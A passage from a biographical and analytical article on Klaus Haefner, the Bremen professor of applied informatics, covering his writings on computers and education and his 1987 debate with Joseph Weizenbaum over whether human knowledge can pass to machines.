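# Klaus Haefner: the Bremen computer scientist and his writings on the computerised society

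## From physics to applied informatics in Bremen

Klaus Haefner, born in Berlin in 1936, is a German physicist and computer scientist who was professor of applied informatics at the University of Bremen until he retired in 2001. He became a public figure in the 1980s, when West Germans were arguing about how computers would change schools, work and daily life, and he wrote a series of books on the subject. In *Die neue Bildungskrise* (The New Education Crisis, 1982), he argued that cheap information processing deprives schools in their existing form of their purpose. He also held that computers continue an evolution of information processing that began with genes. He called for a "humane computerised society" that uses computers everywhere and whose members handle them competently and critically. Contemporaries often took him for an advocate of computerisation, but that label is debatable,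 since his 1980 book has "Big Brother" in its title and its subtitle mentions both the dangers and the opportunities of an informed society.

### Physics in Berlin

KrimDok's *Haefner, Klaus 1936-*, a library authority record used to distinguish authors with similar names, outlines his career. Haefner studied physics at the Free University of Berlin and took his doctorate there in 1965. He later became professor of applied informatics at Bremen, and published mainly on information technology and its social and political importance. The record lists him as a physicist, computer scientist and university teacher. It does not include the posts he held between his doctorate and the Bremen chair, or the year Bremen appointed him.

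Some papers from the late 1960s probably belong in the first of these gaps. In 1967, a K. Haefner and L. Howrey published a three-page paper in *Mutation Research* on gene-controlled sensitivity to ultraviolet light in the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*. The date fits, and KrimDok lists "Haefner, K." as a form of the physicist's name, but this doesn't prove that he was the yeast researcher.

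Ultraviolet light damages DNA, the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary information, and cells can repair the damage. To study this repair, a researcher usually irradiates several strains with the same dose and counts how many cells of each survive to form colonies. If one strain dies at a dose that its relatives withstand, the researcher crosses it with a normal strain. If the offspring inherit the weakness in regular proportions, the cause is a gene, most likely one that the cell needs for repair. If the paper is Haefner's, he had worked on hereditary information in the laboratory long before he wrote about genes and computers as stages of one development. That would explain where the comparison came from, but it would not support the later theory, since a result about damaged yeast has no bearing on whether a computer belongs in the same series as a genome.

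### The move to computing

Haefner, the second guest in *Der Spiegel*'s 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum, said he had been a computer scientist for eighteen years. That puts his move into the field at about 1969, four years after his doctorate.

Haefner could hardly have studied *Informatik* (informatics), the German name for computer science and its applications, any earlier, because German universities were only just introducing it. *Über das neue Studienfach Informatik* (Alefeld, Herzberger and Mayer, 1970) presented it to mathematics and physics teachers as a subject that had emerged in the previous two years. The paper defined it as the sciences of electronic computing machines together with the sciences of the foundations of their use. Nearly all of Haefner's work in the field concerned the second half of this definition, the use of computers. Universities introduced the subject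 partly for economic reasons. According to Streibl (2018), in *»Informatik und Gesellschaft« an der Universität Bremen*, the federal research ministry set up a committee in 1968 to plan degree programmes because the country lacked trained specialists, and the federal and state governments then jointly paid for research and teaching.

Haefner came to applied informatics through computer-assisted instruction (in German *computerunterstützter Unterricht*, or CUU), in which a computer program presents material, sets exercises and responds to the answers. Author languages, which are simplified programming languages for writing lessons, made it practical for people who were not programmers. Gunzenhaeuser and Herczeg (2005) date the standard tools from about 1968, including IBM's Coursewriter, the American Planit, and Lektor, from the universities of Karlsruhe and Stuttgart.

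A lesson in such a language is a set of linked steps. The author writes a passage of text, a question, the expected answers, and the step that follows each answer. A pupil who confuses mass with weight, for example, goes to a page on that confusion and then back to the question, while a pupil who answers correctly moves on. The computer works through these instructions one by one as the pupil responds. It can also store the order in which each pupil took the questions and how many answers were right and wrong. Gunzenhaeuser and Herczeg point out that such data helped to diagnose problems with the program as well as the learner, since the lesson is probably at fault if nearly everyone fails at the same place.

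During the 1970s the method spread through schools and training projects, above all in the United States, where the University of Illinois ran a large system called PLATO. A rehabilitation foundation in Heidelberg used it for vocational training. Chemistry teachers also adopted it, and some went beyond question and answer. STIDON, a program H. Burkhart presented in Berlin in 1972, simulated the tests chemists use to identify an unknown substance.

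Haefner soon began explaining the technique to others. He published a two-part article on teaching strategies in 1971 and 1972, and in 1972 the electronics company Siemens issued an introduction to Planit that he had written with P. Ripota and H. Schramke. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as co-editor, with Klaus Brunnstein and Wolfgang Händler, of the proceedings of a conference on computer-assisted instruction held in Hamburg in August 1974. His own paper in the volume described networks that set out the structure of a school or university subject, as a component of what he called *Infotheken*, a word he formed on the pattern of *Bibliothek* (library). A library lets readers choose their own path, whereas a teaching program leads pupils along one laid down by its author. So by 1974 he was already interested in what happens when people can get at stored knowledge directly,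 which is closer to the theme of his later books than drill at a terminal is.

Another German word, *Bildung*, is central to those books. It means education in a broad sense, the formation of a person's knowledge, judgement and character. German speakers distinguish it from *Ausbildung*, training for an occupation, and the subtitle of *Die neue Bildungskrise* names both as things that information technology challenges. English "education" covers both, so a reader who meets Haefner's "education crisis" in English may think of timetables and examination results. The German title also raises the question of what an educated person is. Computer-assisted instruction around 1970 could do little to answer that question, because the programs recorded whether an answer was right.

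### A reform university

Bremen was an unusual place for a computer scientist. The city had considered founding a university since 1947, and its parliament approved the idea in principle in 1961. By the time planning became concrete, the student movement and the mood of the late 1960s had changed what the planners wanted. Streibl describes the resulting "Bremen model" as an attempt to build a university that was aware of its role in society and took responsibility for it. In 1970, Mayor Hans Koschnick described a place for developing critical awareness of social, political and economic processes.

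In practice this meant project study, in which students worked in groups on a problem for an extended period, drawing on several disciplines as needed. They earned their credits through coursework instead of written and oral examinations. Professors, other staff and students each held a third of the votes in the university's governing bodies, but federal law soon ended this arrangement.

Universität Bremen (1971) explained in the foreword to its first study guide that it was originally due to open in autumn 1973. When the federal government offered money for rapid building to relieve the shortage of student places, the founding senate agreed to begin two years early, in provisional buildings. Teaching began on 19 October 1971. By then the city's government had offered chairs to 79 professors and formally appointed 27 of them. Parts of the teaching programme were improvised, and the founding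 senate declared the whole first semester an experimental phase.

Informatics came late to the university, after long argument. A planning group first met in 1971. In its first paper, the group warned that informatics, being so close to the most advanced technology, was in particular danger of producing streamlined, technocratic degree programmes out of fascination with the machinery. The academic senate voted for a degree in May 1973, and a planning commission then argued over its contents for years. Students could enrol from the winter of 1978/79, some months before the commission finished its final report.

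The report criticised existing degrees for taking most of their problems from applications while treating applications as a side issue to "real" informatics. Bremen's students were to study social fields of application, work in projects, and learn the law of data protection and of *Rationalisierungsschutz*, the protection of employees whose jobs automation changes or removes. Streibl, citing Volker Claus, a Dortmund professor who assessed the plans, describes strong opposition from the national association of faculties and from the education committee of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer scientists' society. Departments elsewhere deliberately left social questions for graduates to meet at work. Claus judged in 1988 that Bremen had absorbed the criticism without giving up the distinctive parts of its plan.

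"Applied informatics", the field of Haefner's chair, had a wider meaning in Bremen than the English phrase suggests. It covered the programs that offices or schools use and how those programs affect the people there.

### What Haefner taught

From the beginning, the degree included compulsory courses under the heading *Informatik und Gesellschaft* (informatics and society). According to Streibl, the main teachers in the 1980s were three professors, Haefner, Wilhelm Steinmüller and Jürgen Friedrich, and two part-time lecturers, Ulrich Briefs and Alfred Büllesbach. Steinmüller was a lawyer who specialised in data protection. In 1986 Friedrich took up the first chair for informatics and society in the German-speaking countries.

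Friedrich described the teaching in 1988. An introductory course covered the philosophy and history of informatics and its place in the economy. Students then studied the uses and effects of computers in firms, public administration, leisure, international relations and the military, and assessed them from the standpoint of different interests. Towards the end, they considered how to avoid harm and design systems that suit the people who work with them. Courses in the second and third semesters covered workplace automation and threats to privacy in more depth. It is not clear from this account which parts Haefner taught.

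His other field was education. Seitz and Treml (1984), in *Zurichtung für die Dritte Industrielle*, introduced him to readers of an education journal as Bremen's professor for informatics and computers in schools. That title differs from the one in the library record and may reflect how educationists saw him, as they knew him through his book on the education crisis.

As one of those teachers, Haefner knew the critics' case at first hand, though this does not make him a critic of computers. Frieder Nake, who had taught at Bremen since 1972, recalled in 1992 that critical observers in the 1970s had seen the computer as an instrument of rationalisation in the hands of the state and of capital. In the first half of the 1980s, Nake wrote, the trade unions and others changed their attitude, and the question became how to shape the technology in a socially acceptable way. Haefner's best-known books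 appeared in those years, and his plan for a humane computerised society appears to answer that question. In Bremen, though, the older suspicion of computers had shaped the degree itself. The university was also sympathetic to Haefner's best-known opponent, Weizenbaum, the American computer scientist who had become a severe critic of his own field, and gave him an honorary doctorate in 1998.

### From teaching programs to society: the main books

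Haefner's conference papers gradually took on a broader subject. In 1980 he spoke to the world congress of the International Federation for Information Processing about an integrated system for information access and telecommunication and its effect on education in the coming decade. He now treated the pupil's terminal as a connection to information in general. In October 1984 he and Wolfgang Arlt edited the proceedings of a Berlin conference on informatics as a challenge to schools and training, which opened with his own paper on education for a humane computerised society. A year later, at the annual meeting of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, he gave a paper on the design of that society as a whole, with a title that no longer mentioned schools.

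He kept to these themes until the end of his career. In the year he retired, he wrote about the university in the computerised society in *Computerisierte Gesellschaft und Hochschule* (Haefner, 2001), a 43-page essay in a volume on universities in the knowledge society.

The books reached a wider public than the papers. *Die neue Bildungskrise* was in its third edition by 1983, as Reading Length's *Klaus Haefner*, a listing of book data, records. The main titles are:

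- 1980: *Der "Große Bruder"* (The "Big Brother"), on the opportunities and dangers for an informed society, published by Econ.
- 1982: *Die neue Bildungskrise* (The New Education Crisis), on the challenge of information technology to education and training; Birkhäuser published the third edition.
- 1984: *Mensch und Computer im Jahre 2000* (Human and Computer in the Year 2000), on the economics and politics of a humane computerised society, also from Birkhäuser.
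- 1987: *Denkzeuge*, a coinage from *denken* (to think) and *Werkzeuge* (tools), on what the computer can do and what people must do themselves.
- 1990: *Sind Computer die besseren Menschen?* (Are Computers the Better Humans?), a book-length dispute with Weizenbaum.
- 1992: *Evolution of Information Processing Systems*, a volume in English that Haefner edited, on information processing in nature and society.

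## Why Haefner thought computers put schools in crisis

In 1964 the philosopher and educationist Georg Picht warned West Germans of an "education catastrophe" because the country had too few teachers and too few school leavers qualified for university. The title of Haefner's *Die neue Bildungskrise* probably alludes to that warning. Picht wanted more schooling of the existing kind, but Haefner (1982) argued that this kind was losing its purpose.

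### The argument of the book

Haefner put his conclusion in a sentence on page 290, which Seitz and Treml quote in their critique of the book. It can be broken down as follows:

1. West German schools, in their present form, pass on information, and they do so through people.
2. Technology makes information easy and cheap to get.
3. Technology also makes the processing of information easy and cheap.
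4. Schools in their present form therefore have no place in the world that is coming.

Haefner's argument depends mainly on the computer's ability to process information. Printing and public libraries had long supplied cheap information without making teachers redundant. But a reader who finds a book on long division still has to do the division, whereas a computer does it for him. Haefner defined information, on page 247, as "knowledge for solving problems". If a machine supplies that kind of knowledge on demand, it takes over much of what pupils went to school to learn to do.

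Haefner's argument that schools must adjust to computers also depends on his political view that society could not restrict computers instead. On page 65, he wrote that people will have to adapt their understanding of themselves to the new world because they lack the strength to slow its development.

The weakest premise is Haefner's description of schools. Schools also look after children while parents work, award the certificates that employers ask for, and bring together children from different families. Cheap computing replaces none of this. Haefner's qualification "in its present form" partly answers this objection, because he had to show only that the ordinary lesson would lose its point, not that schools would close. That depends on whether pupils still have a reason to learn to do what a machine can do.

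In *Lernen mit dem Computer*, the optimistic companion piece to Seitz and Treml's article, Böll and Wedekind (1984) thought the worry was exaggerated. They pointed out that syllabuses had never been chosen for their usefulness, since hardly anyone needs curve sketching at work and few people need their school Latin. People also go on playing chess although the best programs would beat nine out of ten of them. This is a fair answer to the fear that pupils will lose all motivation, but a weaker one to Haefner, because schools still have to explain what justifies the syllabus if usefulness doesn't.

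### The pocket calculator

Haefner illustrated his argument in *Der Spiegel*'s 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum. He said that Stanford University's first teaching programs had been good arithmetic exercises, but then pocket calculators became cheap and did the same operations instantly. He concluded that as soon as someone knows how to teach a skill by computer, the computer can do the whole job without the human.

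A program that teaches multiplication well already contains what a calculator needs. Suppose a drill program asks a pupil for 47 × 6. To mark the answer, it has to calculate the correct result, 282, unless its author has typed in every result beforehand. To explain a mistake, it also needs the steps of the method. A pupil who answers 242 has worked out that 7 × 6 is 42, written down the 2 and forgotten to carry the 4, and the program can identify this mistake only if it contains the carrying step.

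This works for skills that consist in following a fixed procedure, but not for everything a computer can teach. With the author languages of the 1970s, a teacher could type in a list of French words and their translations, and the program could drill the vocabulary without being able to translate a French sentence. Haefner made a related distinction when he said that the pioneers of computer-assisted instruction had promised *Bildung*, which was unattainable, but had got very good results with skills.

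Böll and Wedekind judged the same history more harshly. They wrote that the expensive research projects of the 1960s and 1970s had clearly failed by their own standards, and that few of the programs outlived the projects that produced them. Both judgments can be true, because many of those projects aimed to make up for a shortage of teachers, and a program can teach multiplication without coming close to that goal. But the success that supports Haefner's rule is then a narrow one.

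Böll and Wedekind report that comparative research did not confirm critics' expectation that pupils' arithmetic would decline sharply once calculators entered mathematics lessons. They cite a 1982 publication by Wynands and Wickmann. They add that pupils still have to know the operations and how to apply them, since someone who doesn't understand percentages can't tell which numbers to enter. Haefner could accept all of this, because his complaint was about the hours that schools spent on laborious mental calculation, which he called an annoying part of every arithmetic lesson. The research doesn't settle whether those hours were worthwhile.

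### What he wanted schools to do instead

Haefner called for a "computer driving licence" for everyone, a basic competence comparable to driving. He also wanted schools to concentrate on what machines could not take over. According to Seitz and Treml, he thought education should in future focus on the right half of the brain, which was then popularly associated with music, the senses and feeling. In fact, both halves take part in all of these, but his proposal does not depend on the anatomy, because schools have more time for singing, painting and the emotional life of their pupils if computers do the calculating.

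He thought people would also need inner stability. On page 201 he wrote of an "ultimately religious" self-understanding that would let them live stably and contentedly in their material and informational surroundings. He named no creed in the quoted passage. Seitz and Treml took his point to be partly psychological, that people who have to keep changing and who work beside a machine that outperforms them need some source of self-respect other than their performance. In 1987 Haefner wrote about the loss of meaning again.

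Another part of the plan is harder to reconcile with this. Haefner divided the coming generation into three groups and wanted to plan their education accordingly:

- The "unpredictable" (*die Unberechenbaren*) would carry science and technology forward. The German word also means "incalculable", so it suggests people whose work no computer can do.
- The "substitutable" would operate the new technology, and would always be at risk of losing their jobs to it.
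- The "autonomous" would choose, or have to find, occupations and ways of life outside the automated economy.

He argued that society needed this kind of planning to computerise without resignation or dangerous opposition from the majority. In April 1981 the Bundestag set up a commission on the new information and communication technologies, and the commission's interim report, *Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Neue Informations- und Kommunikationstechniken“* (1983), took up the three-way division. It forecast that 15 per cent of people would be "functional illiterates" whom society could not integrate into its educational and cultural life.

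A school can offer *Bildung* to every child by developing music and feeling. Sorting children by how easily a machine could replace them instead bases their education on the labour market, and requires knowing decades ahead which work machines will take over. The calculator example is a reason to doubt that anyone can know this, because a skill worth teaching at Stanford soon became something a cheap device could do.

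### The congress in Kiel

Haefner put his case to educationists in late March 1984, at the ninth congress of their professional society, the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Erziehungswissenschaft, in Kiel. The theme was work, education and unemployment. According to Seitz and Treml, who were in the audience, he began by complaining that established educational research was ignoring a technology that was about to revolutionise work, leisure and education. The programme seemed to support his complaint. Some participants spent three days on the interpretation of Kant, while a small working group had one morning for information technology in schools and firms. It met in a small lecture hall that was at most two-thirds full.

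Haefner spoke with unusual precision and used visual aids well. A woman in front of the two reporters groaned "Scheiß Technokrat" (roughly, "bloody technocrat") and waved her hands towards the podium as if to wipe something off the board. People in the hall grumbled repeatedly, as though Haefner were to blame for the technologies he was describing. Meanwhile Karl-Eberhard Schorr, a Hamburg professor known for a book on the "technology deficit" in education, tried to leave but couldn't work the metal bar that opened the door, and a student had to get up and help him.

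Seitz and Treml thought the session supported Haefner's charge that educationists were failing to respond, though one session is weak evidence about a whole discipline. They doubted that this failure made much difference, because they thought computers would enter education whether or not educational researchers responded. Word processing, computer-aided drawing and computer-controlled machine tools were already part of vocational training, manufacturers were trying to give their computers away to schools, and education ministers had their plans ready.

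### Seitz and Treml's objections

Treml edited the journal that published the critique, and Seitz was on its editorial staff. The journal covered development education, a field concerned with global poverty and ecology. Treml and Seitz judged computers by the kind of progress the machines served.

Seitz and Treml's first charge was that classroom computers train children to adapt. They expected informatics lessons to matter less than the use of computers in every other subject, because a few specialists could write the programs and everyone else could quickly learn to use them. Pupils would really be acquiring the habit of putting problems into a form that a machine can process, and a general readiness to relearn. Seitz and Treml cited a new mathematics syllabus in Baden-Württemberg that required pupils to describe the solution of a simple problem so that a computer could carry it out. The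 state's premier, Lothar Späth, had just called lifelong willingness to learn the most important condition of future success. Seitz and Treml took this to mean cheerfully retraining every two years because the economy required it.

Haefner's sentence on page 65 supports his critics, since he said there that people must adapt because of their weakness. The syllabus is poorer evidence, because setting out a method in exact steps is ordinary mathematics with or without a computer. It is also odd to hold computer-assisted instruction against him, which the critics thought was the most effective means of this training. On his own argument, a teaching program passes on information more cheaply, so it could only deepen the crisis of a school that does little else.

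Seitz and Treml thought classroom computers would also make children accept the technology, and they considered this second effect far more important. Governments had faced the problem of public acceptance with nuclear power in the 1970s, and they now needed consent to computers in every area of life. As evidence, Seitz and Treml quoted Birgit Breuel, the economics minister of Lower Saxony, who wanted "constructive concepts" against hostility to technology. Her statement appears on page 7 of Haefner's book. They interpreted his plans for music and feeling in the same way, arguing that emotional education would reduce fear and fill the time left empty by automation.

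Breuel's words show what a politician hoped for, and Haefner is not responsible for them just because they appeared in his book. His own wording is more damaging. He wanted a self-understanding that would let people live "stably and contentedly" with the technology, and contented people seldom object. He also argued for sorting pupils as a way to avoid opposition. But he did not promote every use of computers. Seitz and Treml themselves report that he considered the military's computers the riskiest system, because they could set off a nuclear inferno in Europe within minutes.

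Seitz and Treml's last objection was to the claim that children must learn to master the technology so that it would not one day master them. They called this argument ideological. A few corporations dominated the market, and IBM alone had taken in more than 23 billion dollars from computers in 1981. Schools had never thought it necessary to teach children how to repair a washing machine or plant a potato field, so Seitz and Treml doubted that they would now explain the computer for the sake of pupils' independence. They also argued that technical knowledge would give citizens no power over the military's computers.

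Seitz and Treml were right that understanding a machine is different from controlling it. Haefner would need to explain who owns the computers and who decides on their use to support his promise, on page 290, that people could become more human than ever before. He did consider ownership, since Seitz and Treml cite page 69 of his book among their sources on market concentration and mock his wish to share out the profits of automation. But their objection proves less than they wanted. Citizens who understand nothing about military computers have no more power over them than citizens who understand a good deal, and are less able to argue against them. The washing machine example shows that schools had neglected practical independence, but that doesn't justify continuing to neglect it.

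Seitz and Treml were closer to Haefner on education than the tone suggests. They predicted that the future would lack meaning rather than information, and they did not reject computers in principle. Like Haefner, they wanted an education that went beyond knowledge. He hoped it would help people to live with computerisation, while they wanted people to use the time that the technology saved to work out a different kind of progress.

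### Should every pupil learn about computers?

Haefner had connected computer networks with schools before he wrote of a crisis. The title of his 1980 congress paper, *The Concept of an Integrated System for Information Access and Telecommunication (ISIT)*, puts the technical system first and its impact on education second. The book's argument follows the same order, from what the technology makes available to what schools must become.

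The Berlin conference, held half a year after Kiel, was a more sympathetic setting for Haefner, who edited its proceedings with Arlt, *Informatik als Herausforderung an Schule und Ausbildung* (1984). Even there, not all the contributors wanted informatics taught to every pupil. Wynands (1984), in *Informatik in der Sekundarstufe I*, described informatics in the lower secondary years as too much for many pupils but a necessary encouragement for some.

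Policymakers still acted quickly. In December 1984 the joint federal and state commission for educational planning adopted a framework that included basic instruction for all pupils. The commission used the term "information technology education" instead of *Informatik* to distinguish the school course from the university subject and to emphasise the informed user. The states then took different approaches. Baden-Württemberg concentrated on how systems work and on writing programs, while North Rhine-Westphalia wanted pupils to help shape the technology and the social changes it caused. Critics such as the educationist Hartmut von Hentig warned against hasty adaptation and wanted schools to protect direct experience and human contact.

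Böll and Wedekind supported teaching computer skills mainly for the sake of equality, arguing that if schools left the subject out, access to it would depend on what families could buy. They adopted Karl Frey's definition of the new skill as knowing the commands that make application programs do what the user wants. By Haefner's rule about the calculator, such a skill shouldn't last, because machines take over procedures of this kind. Böll and Wedekind mention that prototypes already accepted speech and graphical input. By the end of the decade, forecasts of how many employees would need computer knowledge were falling every year, because programs had become easier to use. Training in how to operate the machines of 1984 would soon have been out of date, while lessons on how computers affect jobs and privacy, like those in Haefner's degree programme at Bremen, would have stayed useful for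 longer.

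## Can everything people know pass to machines? The dispute with Joseph Weizenbaum

Haefner's rule about the pocket calculator covered only the skills that a computer can teach. In March 1987 he made a much larger claim, that people can convert all their conscious experience into computer language. He was speaking with Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a long conversation that the news magazine *Der Spiegel* had arranged. Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish family in 1936. He became known for ELIZA (1966), a program that simulated a psychotherapist, and later for his critical book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

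In *Der Spiegel*'s 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum, the interviewers cast Haefner as the supporter of computers and Weizenbaum as the critic, and were amused to find that Weizenbaum wrote his warnings on a word processor while Haefner dictated to a secretary. The headline came from Weizenbaum's remark that the so-called information explosion was an explosion of nonsense. The English version is by an amateur translator who asks readers to report errors, so no argument should rest on its exact wording.

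### From genes to machines

Haefner defined a computer as a technical system that makes new information from information. Nothing in this definition requires electronics, and he thought the process was far older than humanity. He described three stages:

1. The first genes appeared in cells perhaps three billion years ago. Their information gives rise to new information, in the form of cells and organisms, and the old information remains valid.
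2. Nerve cells made it possible to form new information during an animal's life and to use its experience. Haefner called this learning. Human brains developed from these structures.
3. People now put what they have learned into external machines, which process it further.

Haefner concluded that computerisation is just another step in human evolution, because the whole evolution of information processing consists of such transfers.

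Birdsong illustrates the stages. A songbird's genes build its brain and vocal organ, but in many species the young bird has to hear adults before it can sing properly. A person can then record the song, and a computer can vary it after the bird is dead.

The example also shows a weakness in the theory, because "transfer" means something different at each step. Genes build a brain that can learn but do not supply a song for it to store, whereas programmers give a computer something they already know. The evolution of brains is therefore no evidence that people can transfer everything they know to machines.

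Haefner developed the theory five years later in a book he edited. His opening chapter, Haefner (1992), *Evolution of Information Processing*, dates the turning point to the 1950s. Until then, he wrote, natural systems had done all information processing, and since then the balance between human thinking and machines had kept changing. The date is slightly late, because Harvard's Mark I, which he had named in 1987 as the first big computer, started work in 1944. Offices had used punched-card machines for decades before that.

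The book as a whole, Haefner (1992), *Evolution of Information Processing Systems*, went back further than genes. Sixteen scientists tried to confirm or refute his hypotheses at levels ranging from physics and chemistry to society, with chapters on inorganic matter, the activity of the sun and the organisation of businesses. The publisher announced a new paradigm in which all existing structures on earth result from information processing. But if a rock processes information too, then processing information doesn't make a computer like a brain. It is also hard to think of an observation that would refute the publisher's claim. Haefner was more cautious. In the book's closing pages, Haefner (1992), *Epilogue*, he called the work "a very first attempt" and said that a general theory was still far off.

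In a passage of his 1976 book that the University of Duisburg-Essen reproduces, Weizenbaum wrote that it is no mistake to regard people as processors of information, provided nobody pretends that any single perspective captures the whole person. His 1987 dispute was over how much this description leaves out.

### The equation whose answer is 17

Weizenbaum began with Haefner's definition, arguing that a machine produces information only in the sense that a power station produces energy, by transforming what goes in. If he enters a huge differential equation and gets the number 17, he said, the machine has only transformed the equation. Haefner replied that 17 is new to the user, who would not have started the computer if he had known the answer. Weizenbaum answered that the two digits mean nothing until someone relates them to the problem.

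The two men were using different concepts of information. The physicist Hermann Haken made this point in Haefner's own volume: Haken (1992), *The Concept of Information Seen from the Point of View of Physics*, begins by observing that the word has quite different meanings, among them a message in ordinary language and the scientific sense of Claude Shannon. Shannon, an American mathematician, measured information by the uncertainty it removes. If an equation E has exactly one answer A, the uncertainty about A once E is given is zero:

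H(A | E) = 0

By this measure the calculation adds nothing, as Weizenbaum said. But the measure leaves out the work of solving the equation. Suppose a user cannot solve it and considers every whole number from 1 to 32 equally likely. Haefner was right in her case, because the answer removes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of five yes-or-no questions.

The power station is a poor comparison in any case, because it uses up its coal, while a computer leaves the equation unchanged. Haefner had described information persisting in this way in his account of genes, where the old information stays valid alongside the new.

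Weizenbaum's point about interpretation is better, but it excludes too much. If information exists only where a person interprets it, genes carried none for three billion years before people existed, although cells were using them to build proteins. A computer-controlled lathe will also cut a rod to 17 millimetres whether or not anyone reads the number. People chose the length, so the purpose is theirs, but this does not limit the tasks they can give the machine. Haefner conceded little when he said that he did not insist on the word "production".

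### Poems on Radio Bremen

Haefner then described an experiment in which he and a Radio Bremen presenter read poems to listeners, alternating between ones by people and ones by a computer program, and asked which were which. He said nobody could tell them apart.

He gave no numbers, and the result cannot be judged without knowing how many people took part, how many poems they heard and who selected them. Haefner probably used "nobody" to mean that the audience as a whole did no better than chance, since with a large audience and several poems, some listeners should have scored well by luck. If listeners judge ten poems by tossing a coin, about one in eighteen will get at least eight right. The selection matters because an editor who picks the best ten poems out of a thousand has contributed a good deal of human taste.

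Weizenbaum accepted the result but denied that it proved much. He said the listeners could not hear a difference, but there was one, because a poet expresses an idea, a feeling or an experience, and a computer has none of these.

Weizenbaum had good reason to distrust an audience's impressions. In a Hamburg volume honouring him, the computer scientist Wilfried Brauer explained how Weizenbaum's program ELIZA worked. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, took the sentence apart by a rule attached to the most important one, and reassembled the pieces as a reply. It might answer a remark about a brother by asking to hear more about him. Some users nevertheless formed an emotional attachment to the program. In *Schlecht gealtert* (Aged Badly, 2022), the historian Philipp Sarasin finds Weizenbaum's surprise at this a little feigned, since Weizenbaum had built ELIZA as a deceptive parody.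 But the deception worked, which is reason enough not to infer understanding from a convincing text.

Haefner took the listener's point of view and had not claimed that the program felt anything. When he played Mozart at home, he did not care whether the composer had been thinking of unpaid coal bills as he wrote. He argued that poetry also follows traditions and rules, and that a programmer can base a poetry program on them.

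Haefner's argument is a sound defence of the claim that machines can write poems people enjoy, but it does not make the author irrelevant. A listener can be indifferent to Mozart's coal bills, as Haefner was, and still care whether a person composed the music. Weizenbaum mentioned that he and his four daughters wrote to one another by hand, although all of them could type. If a daughter discovered that a program had composed her father's letters, she would have lost something, even if he might have written every sentence himself.

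### The mother on the underground

The interviewers asked Haefner whether people can transmit every experience they can put into language. He said yes, provided the experience was conscious and someone had thought about it. He said that much of what guides people is unconscious and therefore cannot pass to the outside world.

Within those limits, Haefner called the transfer progressive and unbounded, and he pointed to arithmetic, whose rules people had handed over to computers completely. But arithmetic is a fixed procedure that its rules describe in full. Weizenbaum objected that when a widow describes her grief in a diary and types the diary into a computer, the computer receives her words without the experience. He said the words are just arbitrary data to the computer.

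Weizenbaum gave an example from the underground. A woman sitting opposite him, perhaps poor, comforts her small child with an inimitable movement of her hand after the child falls. He said this teaches the child what it means to be human and to love, and asked how anyone would teach that to a computer.

Haefner answered that the woman's behaviour belongs to the framework of her culture, in which the child is growing up. That may be true, but it supports Weizenbaum's argument. If the child learns from a touch, without words and probably without reflection, then culture passes on much that fails Haefner's own test of being conscious and communicable. Haefner had also said that the inexpressible part of life hardly matters in everyday affairs, but picking up a child who has fallen is an everyday act.

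Later Haefner returned to the woman and described her as a processor of information. While she comforts the child, she is also watching for her stop and noticing the cheerful Weizenbaum opposite. Afterwards she will go shopping, add up the prices in her head and compare the total with what is in her purse. Haefner conceded that people handled this variety better than machines, at least for the foreseeable future. His concession concerned how many things she can do at once, whereas Weizenbaum had asked about love. Haefner also declined to say that people and computers differed in principle. He thought opinions on that could only be provisional and might no longer hold in twenty or thirty years.

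Some of Weizenbaum's other arguments were weaker than this one. He said that a computer which stores day as 1 and night as 0 can never determine when the day ends, while an Englishman may judge it by his tea and a Swiss by the closing of the bank counters. But a programmer can store the height of the sun, or any number between 0 and 1, and add a rule for each country. Weizenbaum also said that after 34 years of marriage he still could not read his wife's thoughts. But if experience does not pass even between husband and wife, its failure to pass into a computer does not distinguish computers from people.

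Haefner's limit was too strict in one respect. He assumed that people have to state what they know before a machine can use it. But programs can learn to recognise faces from examples, even though people cannot say how they recognise a friend. These programs do not settle Weizenbaum's question about the mother, because a machine could learn to reproduce her gesture from films without caring about a child.

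### What the country doctor gives up

Weizenbaum held that even if a skill can pass to a machine, people might still have reason to keep it. Brauer quotes his view, from the 1976 book, that certain acts of thought should be reserved for humans, however capable machines become. Sarasin sees a tension here, since Weizenbaum also argued that artificial intelligence would never reach the human level, and there is little point in forbidding what machines could never do. The two positions are consistent if the restriction is a precaution in case the prediction turns out to be wrong.

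In 1987 he illustrated the danger with a doctor in a small practice outside Boston, who knows his patients by name and examines them himself. A diagnostic computer system comes on the market. The doctor fears he would wrong his patients by doing without it, and it would let him see more of them in less time, so he buys it out of moral conviction. A year or two later he notices that he has lost interest in his patients, because he has become the program's servant.

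Haefner replied that such systems might one day take over routine examinations and leave the doctor more time to attend to his patients as whole people. Neither man had evidence, but the doctor in Weizenbaum's story meant to use the time he saved to see more patients. This counts against Haefner's hope, because the doctor cannot also spend that time on longer conversations with each patient. Haefner's theory of evolution does not determine which he will choose.

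### Machines nobody understands

The interviewers observed that programmers often can't follow what happens inside their own complicated programs and treat them as black boxes, judging them only by their inputs and outputs. Psychologists study people in much the same way. Haefner accepted the analogy but called it unwelcome. He said that people had always been able to live with the part of human beings that nobody can calculate, but that an unpredictable computer is dangerous and contradicts the goal of evolution.

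This brought Haefner close to Weizenbaum. Thomas Barthel, who heard Weizenbaum speak in Hamburg in 1971, recalled his shock at hearing a scientist say that nobody can finish a complex program without errors. Until then, Barthel had blamed himself for the errors in his own programs. Weizenbaum also claimed that people surrender their reason to programs they don't understand. Sarasin is not persuaded, because people don't understand many of their other tools either. But a driver who doesn't understand a gearbox can take it to a mechanic who does, whereas Haefner worried about systems that nobody understands well enough to repair.

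Haefner cited nuclear power stations as a success, saying that computers there condense hundreds of readings a second into a single status report. Weizenbaum objected that losing the detail could be very dangerous in some circumstances, and Haefner admitted that he might be right. Operators need the summary because they cannot read everything, which also makes it hard for them to check.

Haefner's appeal to the goal of evolution is less convincing than the warning. He thought one could infer this goal from the history of the earth and of humanity. That history may show a trend towards more complex information processing, but a trend does not establish a purpose, and a powerful machine that nobody understood would also continue it. To reject such a machine, Haefner needed a judgement about what is good for people, which the theory does not provide.

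### Would people be superseded?

Weizenbaum said the theory led to a terrifyingly inhumane vision. If human brains are the basis for a future technical system, he argued, evolution will overtake humans, who may decline like the dinosaurs while artificial intelligence shows the way forward.

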